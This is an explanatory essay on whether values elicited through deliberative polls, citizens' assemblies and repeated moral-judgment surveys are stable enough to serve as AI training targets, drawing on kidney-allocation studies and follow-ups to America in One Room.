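# How stable are the values that public deliberation produces for AI training?

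## Public deliberation, AI training targets and what stability means

Public deliberation is structured discussion in which members of the public receive information about a question, exchange reasons and then state a judgment. Governments have used it for decades on matters such as abortion law, urban planning and clean energy. More recently, AI companies and researchers have used all or part of its methods to help decide how chatbots should behave. Developers shape that behaviour in the later stages of training by rewarding some responses over others, so somebody has to decide which responses to reward. The rules, rankings or judgments that a model learns to match are its training target.

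Suppose a company is deciding what its chatbot should do when a user asks whether abortion should be legal: give an opinion, or set out the main positions and decline to choose. The company gathers 200 people for a weekend of discussion, and at the end 62% say the chatbot should decline. From this one event, however well run, the company can't tell whether the result would have been the same with another 200 people, with the same people a year later, or with a different facilitator and a differently worded question. It also can't tell whether the model would now behave differently if the figure had been 48%.

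### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

An ordinary survey would put the abortion question to a thousand people by phone or online and record whatever came to mind. Most of them would never have thought about it and would have had little reason to. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what people would say if they had thought about a question. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have held more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

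Organisers begin by surveying a random, representative sample. They invite members of that sample to spend a weekend together, and send them briefing materials that lay out the arguments on each side. Participants talk in small groups with a trained moderator, work out questions, and put them to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey again. Stanford also runs an online version, which Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Polarization*. Groups of 5 to 12 people meet by video, an automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, and the group votes on when to move to the next item.

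The shifts can be large. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, the share of participants who wanted the country to have nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%, while support for humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. The shifts also do not all go in the same political direction. In Sofia in 2007, support for housing the Roma in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, but agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%.

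Stanford University says that the changes in opinion after deliberation "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if it had the chance to become more informed and engaged. This claim covers millions of people who did not take part, and it holds only if a second sample, given the same weekend of deliberation, would reach roughly the same conclusions.

A citizens' assembly produces a text, whereas a deliberative poll produces percentages. According to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes the method, public bodies have used assemblies over 600 times, sometimes calling them citizens' juries, panels or councils. Juries are usually smaller, and researchers call any such group a mini-public. Organisers select members through two lotteries, a process called sortition. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* describes how they often send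 between 10,000 and 30,000 invitations to people picked at random. They then draw members from those who accept, using quotas for traits such as gender, age, location and education so that the final group looks like the community. Local assemblies tend to have 25 to 40 members; national ones in Ireland and France have had 100 to 185.

Members read an information kit of 50 to 200 pages, question experts, and can call in experts of their own. They need at least four full days, and many national assemblies take 15 to 25. Facilitators lead them from learning to discussion to drafting. The members revise the draft recommendations several times, then vote on each one. According to DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, a recommendation needs 75–80% support to enter the final report.

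Because of that bar, an assembly would make no recommendation on the imaginary 62%, whereas a deliberative poll would report the figure and record the minority. The bar also makes an assembly's results less stable, since a proposal with 76% support from one set of members could fail with 73% from another. Quotas do not remove this risk. They match members to the population on age or education, but they can't correct for other differences between people who volunteer for four days of discussion and people who ignore the invitation letter.

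### From a public judgment to a model's behaviour

Public judgments enter a model by three main routes: written principles, rankings of responses, and edits to a company's behaviour document.

Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, trains models using written principles. In its basic form, a model writes two responses to the same prompt, a model picks whichever fits a principle better, and many thousands of these picks become the training signal. The principles together make up a constitution, and each is an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, took such principles from statements that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for this approach because people can read a principle and argue about it, which they cannot easily do with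 a mass of individual ratings. It also notes a drawback, that principles the majority chose would govern the model even when it serves people who rejected them.

In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models. It said that it had replaced its short list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, and that Claude uses this document to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. Someone would presumably have to write out the reasons for a bare public verdict, such as "decline to choose", before adding it to such a document.

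With rankings, nobody writes a rule. People compare responses and the model learns from the comparisons, an approach known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. One common variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to make this quantity small:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log P(y^+\mid x) - \log P(y^-\mid x) - c\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred, $y^-$ is the other response, and $P$ is the probability the model gives to each. The term $c$ is a baseline from a reference model, $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other.

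If all 200 participants compare the same two responses about abortion, one that gives an opinion and one that declines, and 62% prefer the one that declines, then in the ideal case the loss is smallest when the $\sigma$ term for declining equals 0.62. If only 48% preferred it, the term would be 0.48. Training on rankings therefore changes the model roughly in proportion to the shift in opinion, whereas a written rule that follows the majority would switch from declining to giving an opinion. This means a result that is too unstable to base a rule on can still be acceptable as a ranking.

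Most raters have never deliberated, and few developers choose them by lottery. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, brought in the lottery, though without the discussion. They took an existing set of ratings and drew a panel of 145 raters to match the US adult population on seven traits. One set of models learned from that panel alone (the "hard panel"). Another learned from everyone, with each rater weighted by the chance of being drawn (the "soft panel"). Sana and colleagues show that the two are linked:

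$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{hard}}] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i L_i$$

The left side is the hard-panel loss averaged over every panel that the lottery might draw. On the right side, $k$ is the panel size, $p_i$ is rater $i$'s chance of selection and $L_i$ is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. The soft panel is therefore equivalent to averaging over endless repeats of the selection. On a test against principles from a representative US sample, the hard-panel models did best, and the soft-panel models beat those trained on the unweighted pool. But the main experiments used a single draw, so some of the hard panel's lead over the soft panel could be due to luck. The panel also included raters from outside the United States, because the quotas covered characteristics such as age and religion but not country of residence.

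The remaining way for public deliberation to reach training is through a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked responses, and researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed edits for internal review. The Spec is a looser target than a loss function. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that the Spec usually describes behaviour it is aiming for zero to three months ahead, and that its production models do not fully match the text because training lags behind edits and models sometimes generalise in unintended ways. A public verdict that changes the Spec may therefore not be fully reflected in how the models behave.

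### Four kinds of stability

Stability over time means that the same people give the same answers when asked again later. To test this, the company would go back to its 200 participants after a year and see whether about 62% still wanted the chatbot to decline. Opinions may drift back towards where they were before the event, which researchers call reversion.

Stability across panels means that different groups from the same population reach the same result. Some difference is unavoidable. If the true figure is 62% and every answer is independent, two panels of 200 will differ by more than 9.5 points about one time in twenty by chance alone. But answers after deliberation are not independent, because people in the same room have heard the same things. With ten people to a room and a correlation of only 0.05 between their answers, that threshold rises to about 11 points.

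There is some evidence that people's discussion groups have more than a trivial effect on their opinions. Goyal and colleagues studied 116 groups at a 2021 event held with 38 American colleges and universities, and had a language model score 6,232 statements from 0 (against the proposal) to 2 (for it). Where the average statement in a group was one point more favourable, opinion in that group moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0-to-10 scale. People who had said nothing on the topic also moved, by 1.19 points. The study allowed for each group's starting opinions, but it is observational, and the briefing materials may have swayed both what people said and how they voted. Still, if discussion has even half the estimated effect, the result depends partly on who happens to be grouped together.

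Stability across procedures means that the result holds when the framing or facilitation changes. Nobody would expect the same percentages if the company asked whether the chatbot should "be honest about its view" as if it asked whether the chatbot should "try to influence users on abortion". *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions* recounts a well-known experiment by the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault. In this ordinary survey, 85% would let a hate group hold a rally when the question opened with the importance of free speech, and 45% when it opened with the risk of violence. Deliberation might shrink such gaps, since participants hear both considerations whichever one the question mentions. Or the organisers' framing might shape the briefing materials and everything that follows.

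Stability in translation means that different analysts or models turn the same public input into the same rules and the same behaviour. Even if the 62% is taken as given, two analysts can write different rules from it. One writes "Choose the response that least expresses an opinion on abortion", and the model learns to refuse the subject. Another writes "Choose the response that most fairly presents each side", and the model produces four balanced paragraphs. Both can reasonably claim to have followed the panel. The panel in the example also didn't say whether it wanted a hard rule, which no user can override, or a default that gives way when the user insists on an opinion, so someone at OpenAI would have to choose.

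A result can be stable in one of these ways but not in another. For example, the 200 people might stand by their answer for ten years while a second panel stands just as firmly by the opposite answer.

### Why a control group is needed

People change their answers between surveys even without deliberating. A few ticked a box carelessly the first time. Others have since thought about the subject, perhaps because the first survey prompted them to, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. News between the surveys can also change people's answers. A before-and-after comparison combines these changes with the effect of deliberation, so researchers randomly assign some people to a control group that answers both surveys but doesn't deliberate. If support for declining rises from 50% to 62% among the deliberators and from 50% to 55% among the controls, then deliberation accounts for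 7 of the 12 points.

Two online forums that Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook, indicate how much people's relative positions change. In the 2022 forum, 6,342 people from 32 countries deliberated, and 6,101 controls only answered the surveys. Goyal and colleagues took pairs of respondents and checked whether the one who gave the higher score before the forum also did so afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. On the median question it was 0.248 for the deliberators, meaning that 62% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The controls' median was 0.296, or 65% of pairs, so most of the reshuffling happened without any discussion. Deliberation added some more on 69 of 71 questions.

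Increased agreement can be misleading in the same way. Opinions among the 2022 deliberators drew slightly closer together, with a median fall in variance of 4.0%, but the controls converged more, by 6.8%. Without a control group, an organiser might have credited the discussion with building consensus.

Random noise can also produce apparent moderation, in which people who start at an extreme tend to move towards the middle. Goyal and colleagues measured moderation as the correlation between a person's first answer and the change that followed, with the sign reversed. If both answers are independent random noise with the same variance $s^2$, the change has variance $2s^2$ and covariance $-s^2$ with the first answer. The correlation is then $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the measure is about 0.71 even though nobody's views have become more moderate. The 2022 deliberators scored 0.591 and the controls 0.582.

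Pew Research Center (2021) looked for panel conditioning in its own national panel, partly by having some members answer several more surveys than others. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports little evidence of resulting errors in the panel's estimates. This is consistent with the Meta figures because Pew's estimates describe the group as a whole, and a group's total can stay the same while individual members change their answers.

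### Totals, individuals and reasons

If the 200 participants answer again after a month and 62% still want the chatbot to decline, many of them could still have changed their minds. Forty people could have switched in each direction, so that two in five changed their answer while the total stayed the same. The total would look fairly steady even if every participant answered at random, with a 62% chance of choosing "decline". A steady total might be enough for a company that needs one rule, but it should not satisfy a company that claims its model reflects people's considered values, since people who answered at random would have no considered values on this question.

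However, a change of answer is not always a fault. One participant switches sides because she misread the question the first time. Another switches because he learned that the same chatbot talks to millions of people, and he now worries about its influence on an election. Deliberation is meant to produce changes like his, so a difference between the answers before and after the weekend does not count against the result. Testing stability means comparing the answers given after deliberation with the same people's later answers, or with those of another panel after its own weekend.

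Random changes of opinion mostly cancel out in a large group, but changes made for a reason tend to lean one way and should recur wherever people meet the same reason. In the college discussions, Goyal and colleagues found that opinion followed the balance of talk more closely in rooms where speakers justified their points better, as defenders of deliberation would hope. But they measured justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. If a participant changes sides because a neighbour described a disturbing conversation with a chatbot, that participant has a reason, but a panel without that neighbour might never hear it.

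## Repeated moral judgments about who should receive a kidney

The control groups in the Meta forums showed that people change their answers even without deliberating. Two studies by overlapping teams, mostly at Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities, measured how often people change their answers to the moral question of which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Transplant networks already use software to match donors with patients, and some researchers want that software to reflect the public's moral views. These researchers usually survey each person only once, which works if people would give the same answers on another day.

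### The same patients, up to twenty times

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, which recruited 30 and 82 people. Participants had up to ten online sessions over two weeks, and in each session they chose 60 times which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the details and swapped the patients' positions on the screen to make the repeats harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, and the results cover the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

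The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be divisive. In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, could work after the transplant and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 10 years, could not work, had no dependents and was much more overweight. Almost everyone chose the first patient every time. In one divisive pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years of life, had waited three years and had no dependents. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

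Response stability is the share of a person's answers that match that person's most frequent one. For person $i$ and repeated pair $S$:

$$RS(S;i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ gave the more frequent answer to } S}{\text{times } i \text{ answered } S}$$

Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 59% over twenty answers, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. A score of 86% is therefore less impressive than it would be on a scale that started at zero.

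Average stability was about 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 90% on the four pairs that divided participants. Those four exclude two pairs from the first study that were labeled "divisive" but on which 92% of answers went the same way. Boerstler and colleagues report that 10–18% of answers changed on controversial pairs overall, although their averages for individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

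These percentages show how often people departed from their usual answer, but a person's answers in two sessions will differ more often than that. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers in two sessions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average for the 52.9% pair is closer to 20%, because some participants never changed their answer and others changed it constantly. A company that asked this question twice should therefore expect about one person in five to switch.

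In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version with eight facts about each patient, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks. Their sessions were about two days apart on average, and they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Answers were most stable when one patient had a single advantage, such as five more years of life, and the other was better placed on everything else. People who keep returning are probably more careful than those who leave, so the rate in the general public could be higher.

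### Is it just kidneys?

Similar variation appears on other moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save five, and repeated the questions six to eight days later. Depending on the dilemma, 8–20% of people (14% on average) switched sides of a seven-point scale. More than half reversed at least one judgment, so the result can't be due to a few erratic people.

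Answers to moral questions are not unusually unstable either. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions*, people chose between being dead and living in the worst possible health, and 83% of their choices matched when they answered again. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, 71% of repeated choices about gambles matched, but the researchers had deliberately repeated choices that were close to a toss-up.

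Judgments about chatbots may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. When the original preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons, not much better than chance. The sample is tiny, but teams that OpenAI funded to test public input also reported views changing from day to day. However, many people already have a view about abortion, whereas few have one about two imaginary kidney patients. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found across five studies and 19 topics that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as moral matters. Views on what a chatbot should say about abortion might be somewhat more stable for the same reason, or the question might be as unfamiliar as the kidney pairs.

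### Fitting a rule to each session

Six repeated pairs can show that answers changed, but not whether a person's whole approach did. Both teams therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. The model estimates how that person weighed dependents, waiting time and so on, and can then predict the person's choice for any new pair. Model stability is how far two of these session models agree beyond what chance would produce. Keswani and colleagues define it, apart from a technical adjustment for division by zero, as:

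$$MS(j_1,j_2;i) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\frac{p^{obs}-p^{exp}}{1-p^{exp}}\right]$$

$j_1$ and $j_2$ are two sessions, and $T$ is a random set of new pairs (10,000 in practice). The term $p^{obs}$ is the share of those pairs on which the two models choose the same patient, $p^{exp}$ is the share expected by chance, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ averages over possible sets. If the models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

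Boerstler and colleagues used a simpler measure, raw agreement. Models of two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of new pairs on average. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 answers per model, so they also simulated a participant who followed one fixed list of rules without error. Models of that participant's sessions agreed on 88–89% of pairs. The researchers take the gap as evidence that real people change how they decide. But a person with constant priorities who made occasional mistakes would also show lower agreement than the simulated participant.

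The larger study has better evidence of drift. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the time between two sessions grew, whereas random slips alone should leave sessions ten days apart as similar as sessions two days apart. But the correlation was only −0.12, so most of the disagreement between sessions has little to do with the time between them.

### Which answers changed

Close calls changed most. Both teams estimated how much weight $\beta_F$ each person put on each feature $F$, and used the weights to score the two patients. The difficulty of a pair is then

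$$\text{difficulty}(A,B;i) = -\left|\sum_F \beta_F^{(i)}(A_F - B_F)\right|$$

which is highest, at zero, when the two patients score the same. A pair can be hard for one participant and easy for another. There is a possible circularity here, since people who answer erratically tend to get small estimated weights, and small weights make every pair look difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and they still found a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in scores and stability on the divisive pairs.

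Carelessness looks like a weaker explanation, because on the 52.9% pair people took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because the patients in one easy pair differed on all five features and that pair still had 99% stability.

People who relied on more features were also less stable. Keswani and colleagues measured this reliance with entropy, which is zero if one feature decides everything and rises as the weight spreads out. They estimated that someone who weighs four features equally would be about 8 percentage points less stable than someone who weighs two equally, holding the difficulty of the pair and response time constant. This could matter for deliberation, which tends to give people more considerations to weigh.

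### Moral change and noise

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes of mind that come from reflection, which they call legitimate, and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, which they regard as morally arbitrary. (Which of two conflicting judgments to train on is a further problem, even when the reasons are known.)

To look for different kinds of change, Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures of stability. The 147 people who were stable on both relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and kept changing the weights. People who simplified may have worked out what they care about, or they may have been saving effort in their fourth session of 60 choices. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot separate these explanations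 and that studies need to collect people's reasons too.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants about their reasons in a third round. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Participants who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were also more likely to reverse again, whereas a change based on a good reason would usually last. This is fairly good evidence that most of the changes were not reasoned, even though people's reports about their own thinking are unreliable.

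Some answers may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A change in the rater's values seems unlikely to explain such different scores.

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they instead trained the language model GPT-2 on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because if a person randomly departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 15% of the time. But for the least stable group, errors also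 grew with distance from the training session in three of four tests, as they would if people's priorities had changed.

None of these experiments included deliberation, so they don't show whether it would reduce the variation. Discussion might give people a reason to settle a close call, or it might make them less sure. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, and four changed their opinions while explaining them, even though nobody was arguing the other side.

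### What happens to the majority

Both kidney studies measured individuals, and neither tested whether the group's overall choice changed from one session to the next. A simple calculation suggests that it often wouldn't. Suppose that 60% of people usually favour patient A, and that on any given day each person flips to the other answer with probability 0.15. The expected share for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.57$$

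or 57%. More generally, if a share $p$ usually favours A and the flip probability is $f$, A's expected lead over 50% is $(1-2f)(p-0.5)$. Flipping shrinks the lead by 30% here but, as long as $f$ is below one half, does not reverse it on average. A second survey would show about 57% again, because the first one already contained its own flips.

In a real example from outside ethics, *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* found that only 57.9% of repeated choices matched, but the shares choosing each option did not differ significantly between the two rounds. That similarity in overall shares may be enough for a health planner. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a survey on the value of health gains for children, argues that decision makers need reproducible survey results more than they need individuals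 to answer consistently.

Close majorities are less likely to hold when the same people answer the same question again. If 120 of 200 people usually favour A, the chance that A fails to get a majority on a given day is below 1%. If 106 do, the chance is about 23%. Boerstler and colleagues similarly say that, for their 52.9% pair, the instability makes it difficult to be certain that A is the group's choice.

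A citizens' assembly could miss its 75% threshold in the same way, even if its members stayed the same. Suppose 80% of them usually favour a recommendation, and each member departs from their usual view 12% of the time, the rate on the second study's least divided controversial pair. The expected vote in favour would then be 73%.

All of this assumes that A's supporters and B's supporters flip equally often and independently. If only A's supporters flip, each with probability 0.25, the average flip rate is still 15%, but A's share falls from 60% to 45%. A news story that pushed everyone toward the same option could have a similar effect.

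A study by Ghafouri and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It compared the scores each person had given to similar chatbot prompts when rating how harmful they were. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that individuals change their answers mainly in one direction, and part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But a developer who discards unstable answers as noise could also change the majority verdict.

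## How long opinions lasted after America in One Room

The kidney studies measured how steady people's answers are when they haven't deliberated. Researchers have to survey participants again months after a deliberative event to find out whether opinions last longer once people have heard the arguments. One of the most detailed follow-ups was of America in One Room, a deliberative poll that James Fishkin's team at Stanford ran in September 2019 with NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago.

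### The weekend in Dallas

The organisers hosted 526 registered voters at a Dallas hotel from Thursday to Sunday, and 523 of them completed the final survey. Another 844 people formed the control group. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, which kept the same members all weekend. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend.

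In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. A proposal qualified if at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans were at the other, and if most members of each party who took a side were on the same side as those party members at the end of the scale.

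On 20 of the 26 proposals, the average positions of the two parties moved closer together, sometimes even though both parties moved in the same direction. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. The gap between their averages shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33 because the Republicans moved further. On other proposals, the Democrats moved toward the Republicans. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a $15 federal minimum wage, for which Democratic support fell from 83% to 59%.

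### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020. To track overall movement they gave each person a policy-based score, which is the average of that person's ratings of the 26 polarised proposals:

$$PBS_i = \frac{1}{26}\sum_{q=1}^{26} r_{iq}$$

Here $r_{iq}$ is person $i$'s rating of proposal $q$, flipped where necessary so that 0 is always the most liberal answer and 10 the most conservative. For example, a rating of 2 for a proposal that Democrats favour becomes an 8.

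The participants' average score was 4.14 before the weekend, 3.87 at the end of it and 4.05 ten months later. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the three averages, the share of the change that remained is

$$R = \frac{x_3 - x_1}{x_2 - x_1} = \frac{4.05-4.14}{3.87-4.14} = \frac{-0.09}{-0.27} \approx 33\%$$

so opinion had gone about two-thirds of the way back. Random changes of the kind found in the kidney studies are unlikely to explain this, because they would mostly cancel out in an average over 491 people.

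The same calculation gives very different results for the five issue areas.

| Issue area | Before | Just after | Ten months later | Share of change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None (passed its starting point) |

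The overall score understates the weekend's effect because participants moved right on the economy and left on everything else. It also hides that the two largest shifts, on immigration and foreign policy, mostly disappeared. Nearly all of the shift on health care lasted, but it was small, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which began between the two surveys, may also have changed the views of people who did not attend.

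The control group matters for the overall score as well. The remaining 0.09 points were statistically significant when the researchers looked at participants alone. But *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that the long-term effects appear to "wash out" in comparison with the controls. In other words, the researchers could no longer tell the participants' movement since September apart from that of people who had not deliberated. (A research brief from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, describes the remaining difference as significant compared with the control group, which contradicts the article it summarises.)

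Feelings about the other party changed in a similar way. Over the weekend, the warmth that Republicans with the strongest policy views felt towards Democrats rose from 5 to 29 on a 100-point scale. A year later, according to PolicyEd, participants' feelings had mostly returned to their earlier levels.

### Engagement and voting

The weekend seems to have had a more lasting effect on people's engagement in politics. In the 2020 follow-ups, participants were more likely than controls to think their political opinions were "worth listening to", to follow the election campaign closely, and to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. In October, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points among the controls.

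Some of that difference comes from who attended. The participants started 0.33 points more liberal than the controls on the policy-based score, which is more than the 0.27 points they moved over the weekend. They also included more graduates. Fishkin and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences. They fitted a model to the control group that predicted vote choice from traits such as age, education, party and earlier opinions of both candidates, then applied it to the participants. The model predicted most participants' votes well, but those who had started slightly left of centre, with scores between 3 and 5, chose Biden more often than it predicted.

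The researchers also estimated how much of the effect on voting came from the weekend's change in policy views. That change raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 in the slightly left-of-centre group. Both figures are well below the 15-point difference in Biden's raw share, although deliberation may also have affected votes in other ways. The event was unusual in that it included town-hall discussions with presidential candidates, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* page, and drew coverage from national newspapers and broadcasters. Either the town halls or the coverage might have increased participants' interest in politics independently of the small-group discussions.

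*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports a related effect from a later online event. In 2021, 962 people discussed climate and energy, while 661 controls only answered the surveys. A year later, participants who thought climate was important to their vote were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress than participants who didn't. Among the controls, the importance of climate made little difference.

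These are real benefits for a democracy, but they do little to help an AI company decide what its chatbot should say about abortion, because a participant can become more eager to vote and still return to their earlier opinion.

### A second event, re-surveyed after three months

In June 2023 the organisers held an online version about reforming the American political system. More than 500 registered voters discussed topics such as voter access, campaign finance and the Supreme Court on Stanford's video platform. The organisers surveyed them and a control group again about three months later. This time the changes of opinion "largely persist", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study.

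| Position | Before | Just after | Three months later | Points remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Oppose letting parties and other groups challenge voters' eligibility at the polls and during the count | 49% | 72% | 59% | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 5 of 9 (56%) |
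| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Keep single-member districts | 46% | 40% | 39% | 7, after a change of 6 |

Across the six positions, 42 of the 65 points of change remained, or about 65%. This is roughly twice the share that remained of the overall score in 2019, although the first figure is based on the number of supporters and the second on average ratings on a scale.

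The three largest shifts lost about half their size, while the three smallest lost nothing. That could be a coincidence, because when the original shift is small, a small error can greatly change the share that remains. If support for non-partisan electoral officers had ended at 52% instead of 54%, a difference well within sampling error for 500 people, 60% of the shift would have remained instead of 100%.

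Opinions also changed differently across the parties, which the overall figures don't show. Republican support for non-partisan electoral officers rose from 49% to 55% over the event, then fell back to 50%. Overall support stayed at 54% only because support rose among other participants. For an organiser who hoped for lasting agreement between the parties, this result is less encouraging than the overall figure.

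### Why more of the change remained

Part of the answer is how the lab chose which results to report. According to a footnote in the follow-up study, every policy change the study describes was still significant after three months, compared with the control group, so any proposal on which opinion had fully reverted would have been left out. In 2019, the researchers instead classified the 26 polarised proposals by people's answers before the weekend, so they included proposals whether or not the change lasted.

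Selection of this kind can make opinions look durable even when they aren't. Suppose a third of the change survives on every proposal. Because of sampling error, some proposals will appear to keep two-thirds of their change and others none, and mainly the first group will pass the test. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has published more than the summary, and its *Results of America in One Room* links to fuller tables. The changes in the summary also held up against a control group, unlike the overall score in 2019. So deliberation can have effects on policy views that last three months, but 65% is probably too high an estimate of how much of the change usually remains.

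The shorter interval could explain the rest on its own. If opinions lose the same fraction of their remaining change every month, and 65% is left after three months, then after ten months the share left would be

$$R(10) = R(3)^{10/3} = 0.65^{10/3} \approx 0.24$$

or 24%. This is actually less than the 33% that remained in 2019. There is no particular reason to think that opinions decay at a constant rate, and the ballot audits didn't decay at all. But the calculation shows that the two events might have been equally durable, with the organisers simply returning sooner to one of them.

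Campaign messages could also have pulled participants back toward their party's positions. The July 2020 survey took place four months before a bitter presidential election, whereas in the autumn of 2023 the next one was over a year away. Controls lived through the 2020 campaign too, but it could have left their opinions unchanged because they hadn't moved away from their party's positions in the first place.

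There is some evidence that opinion changes from deliberation can survive an election campaign. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu followed up a July 2024 event with over 400 young people, once before that year's presidential election and once after it. Siu reports "some persistent opinion changes", including on energy and on the regulation of social media. Without figures, it's hard to tell how much of the change lasted. The interval was again only a few months.

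The topic may matter too, but selection and the shorter interval seem to be better explanations, because both would produce this kind of difference whatever the topic was. Most Americans have heard for years what their party thinks about immigration, and a participant who softens on it will hear the party's view again at home. Fewer have heard a party line on random ballot audits, so participants who change their minds about audits face less pressure to change back. But health care is among the most partisan issues in American politics, and in 2019 opinions on it kept more of their change than opinions in any other area.

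### Energy options in Idaho

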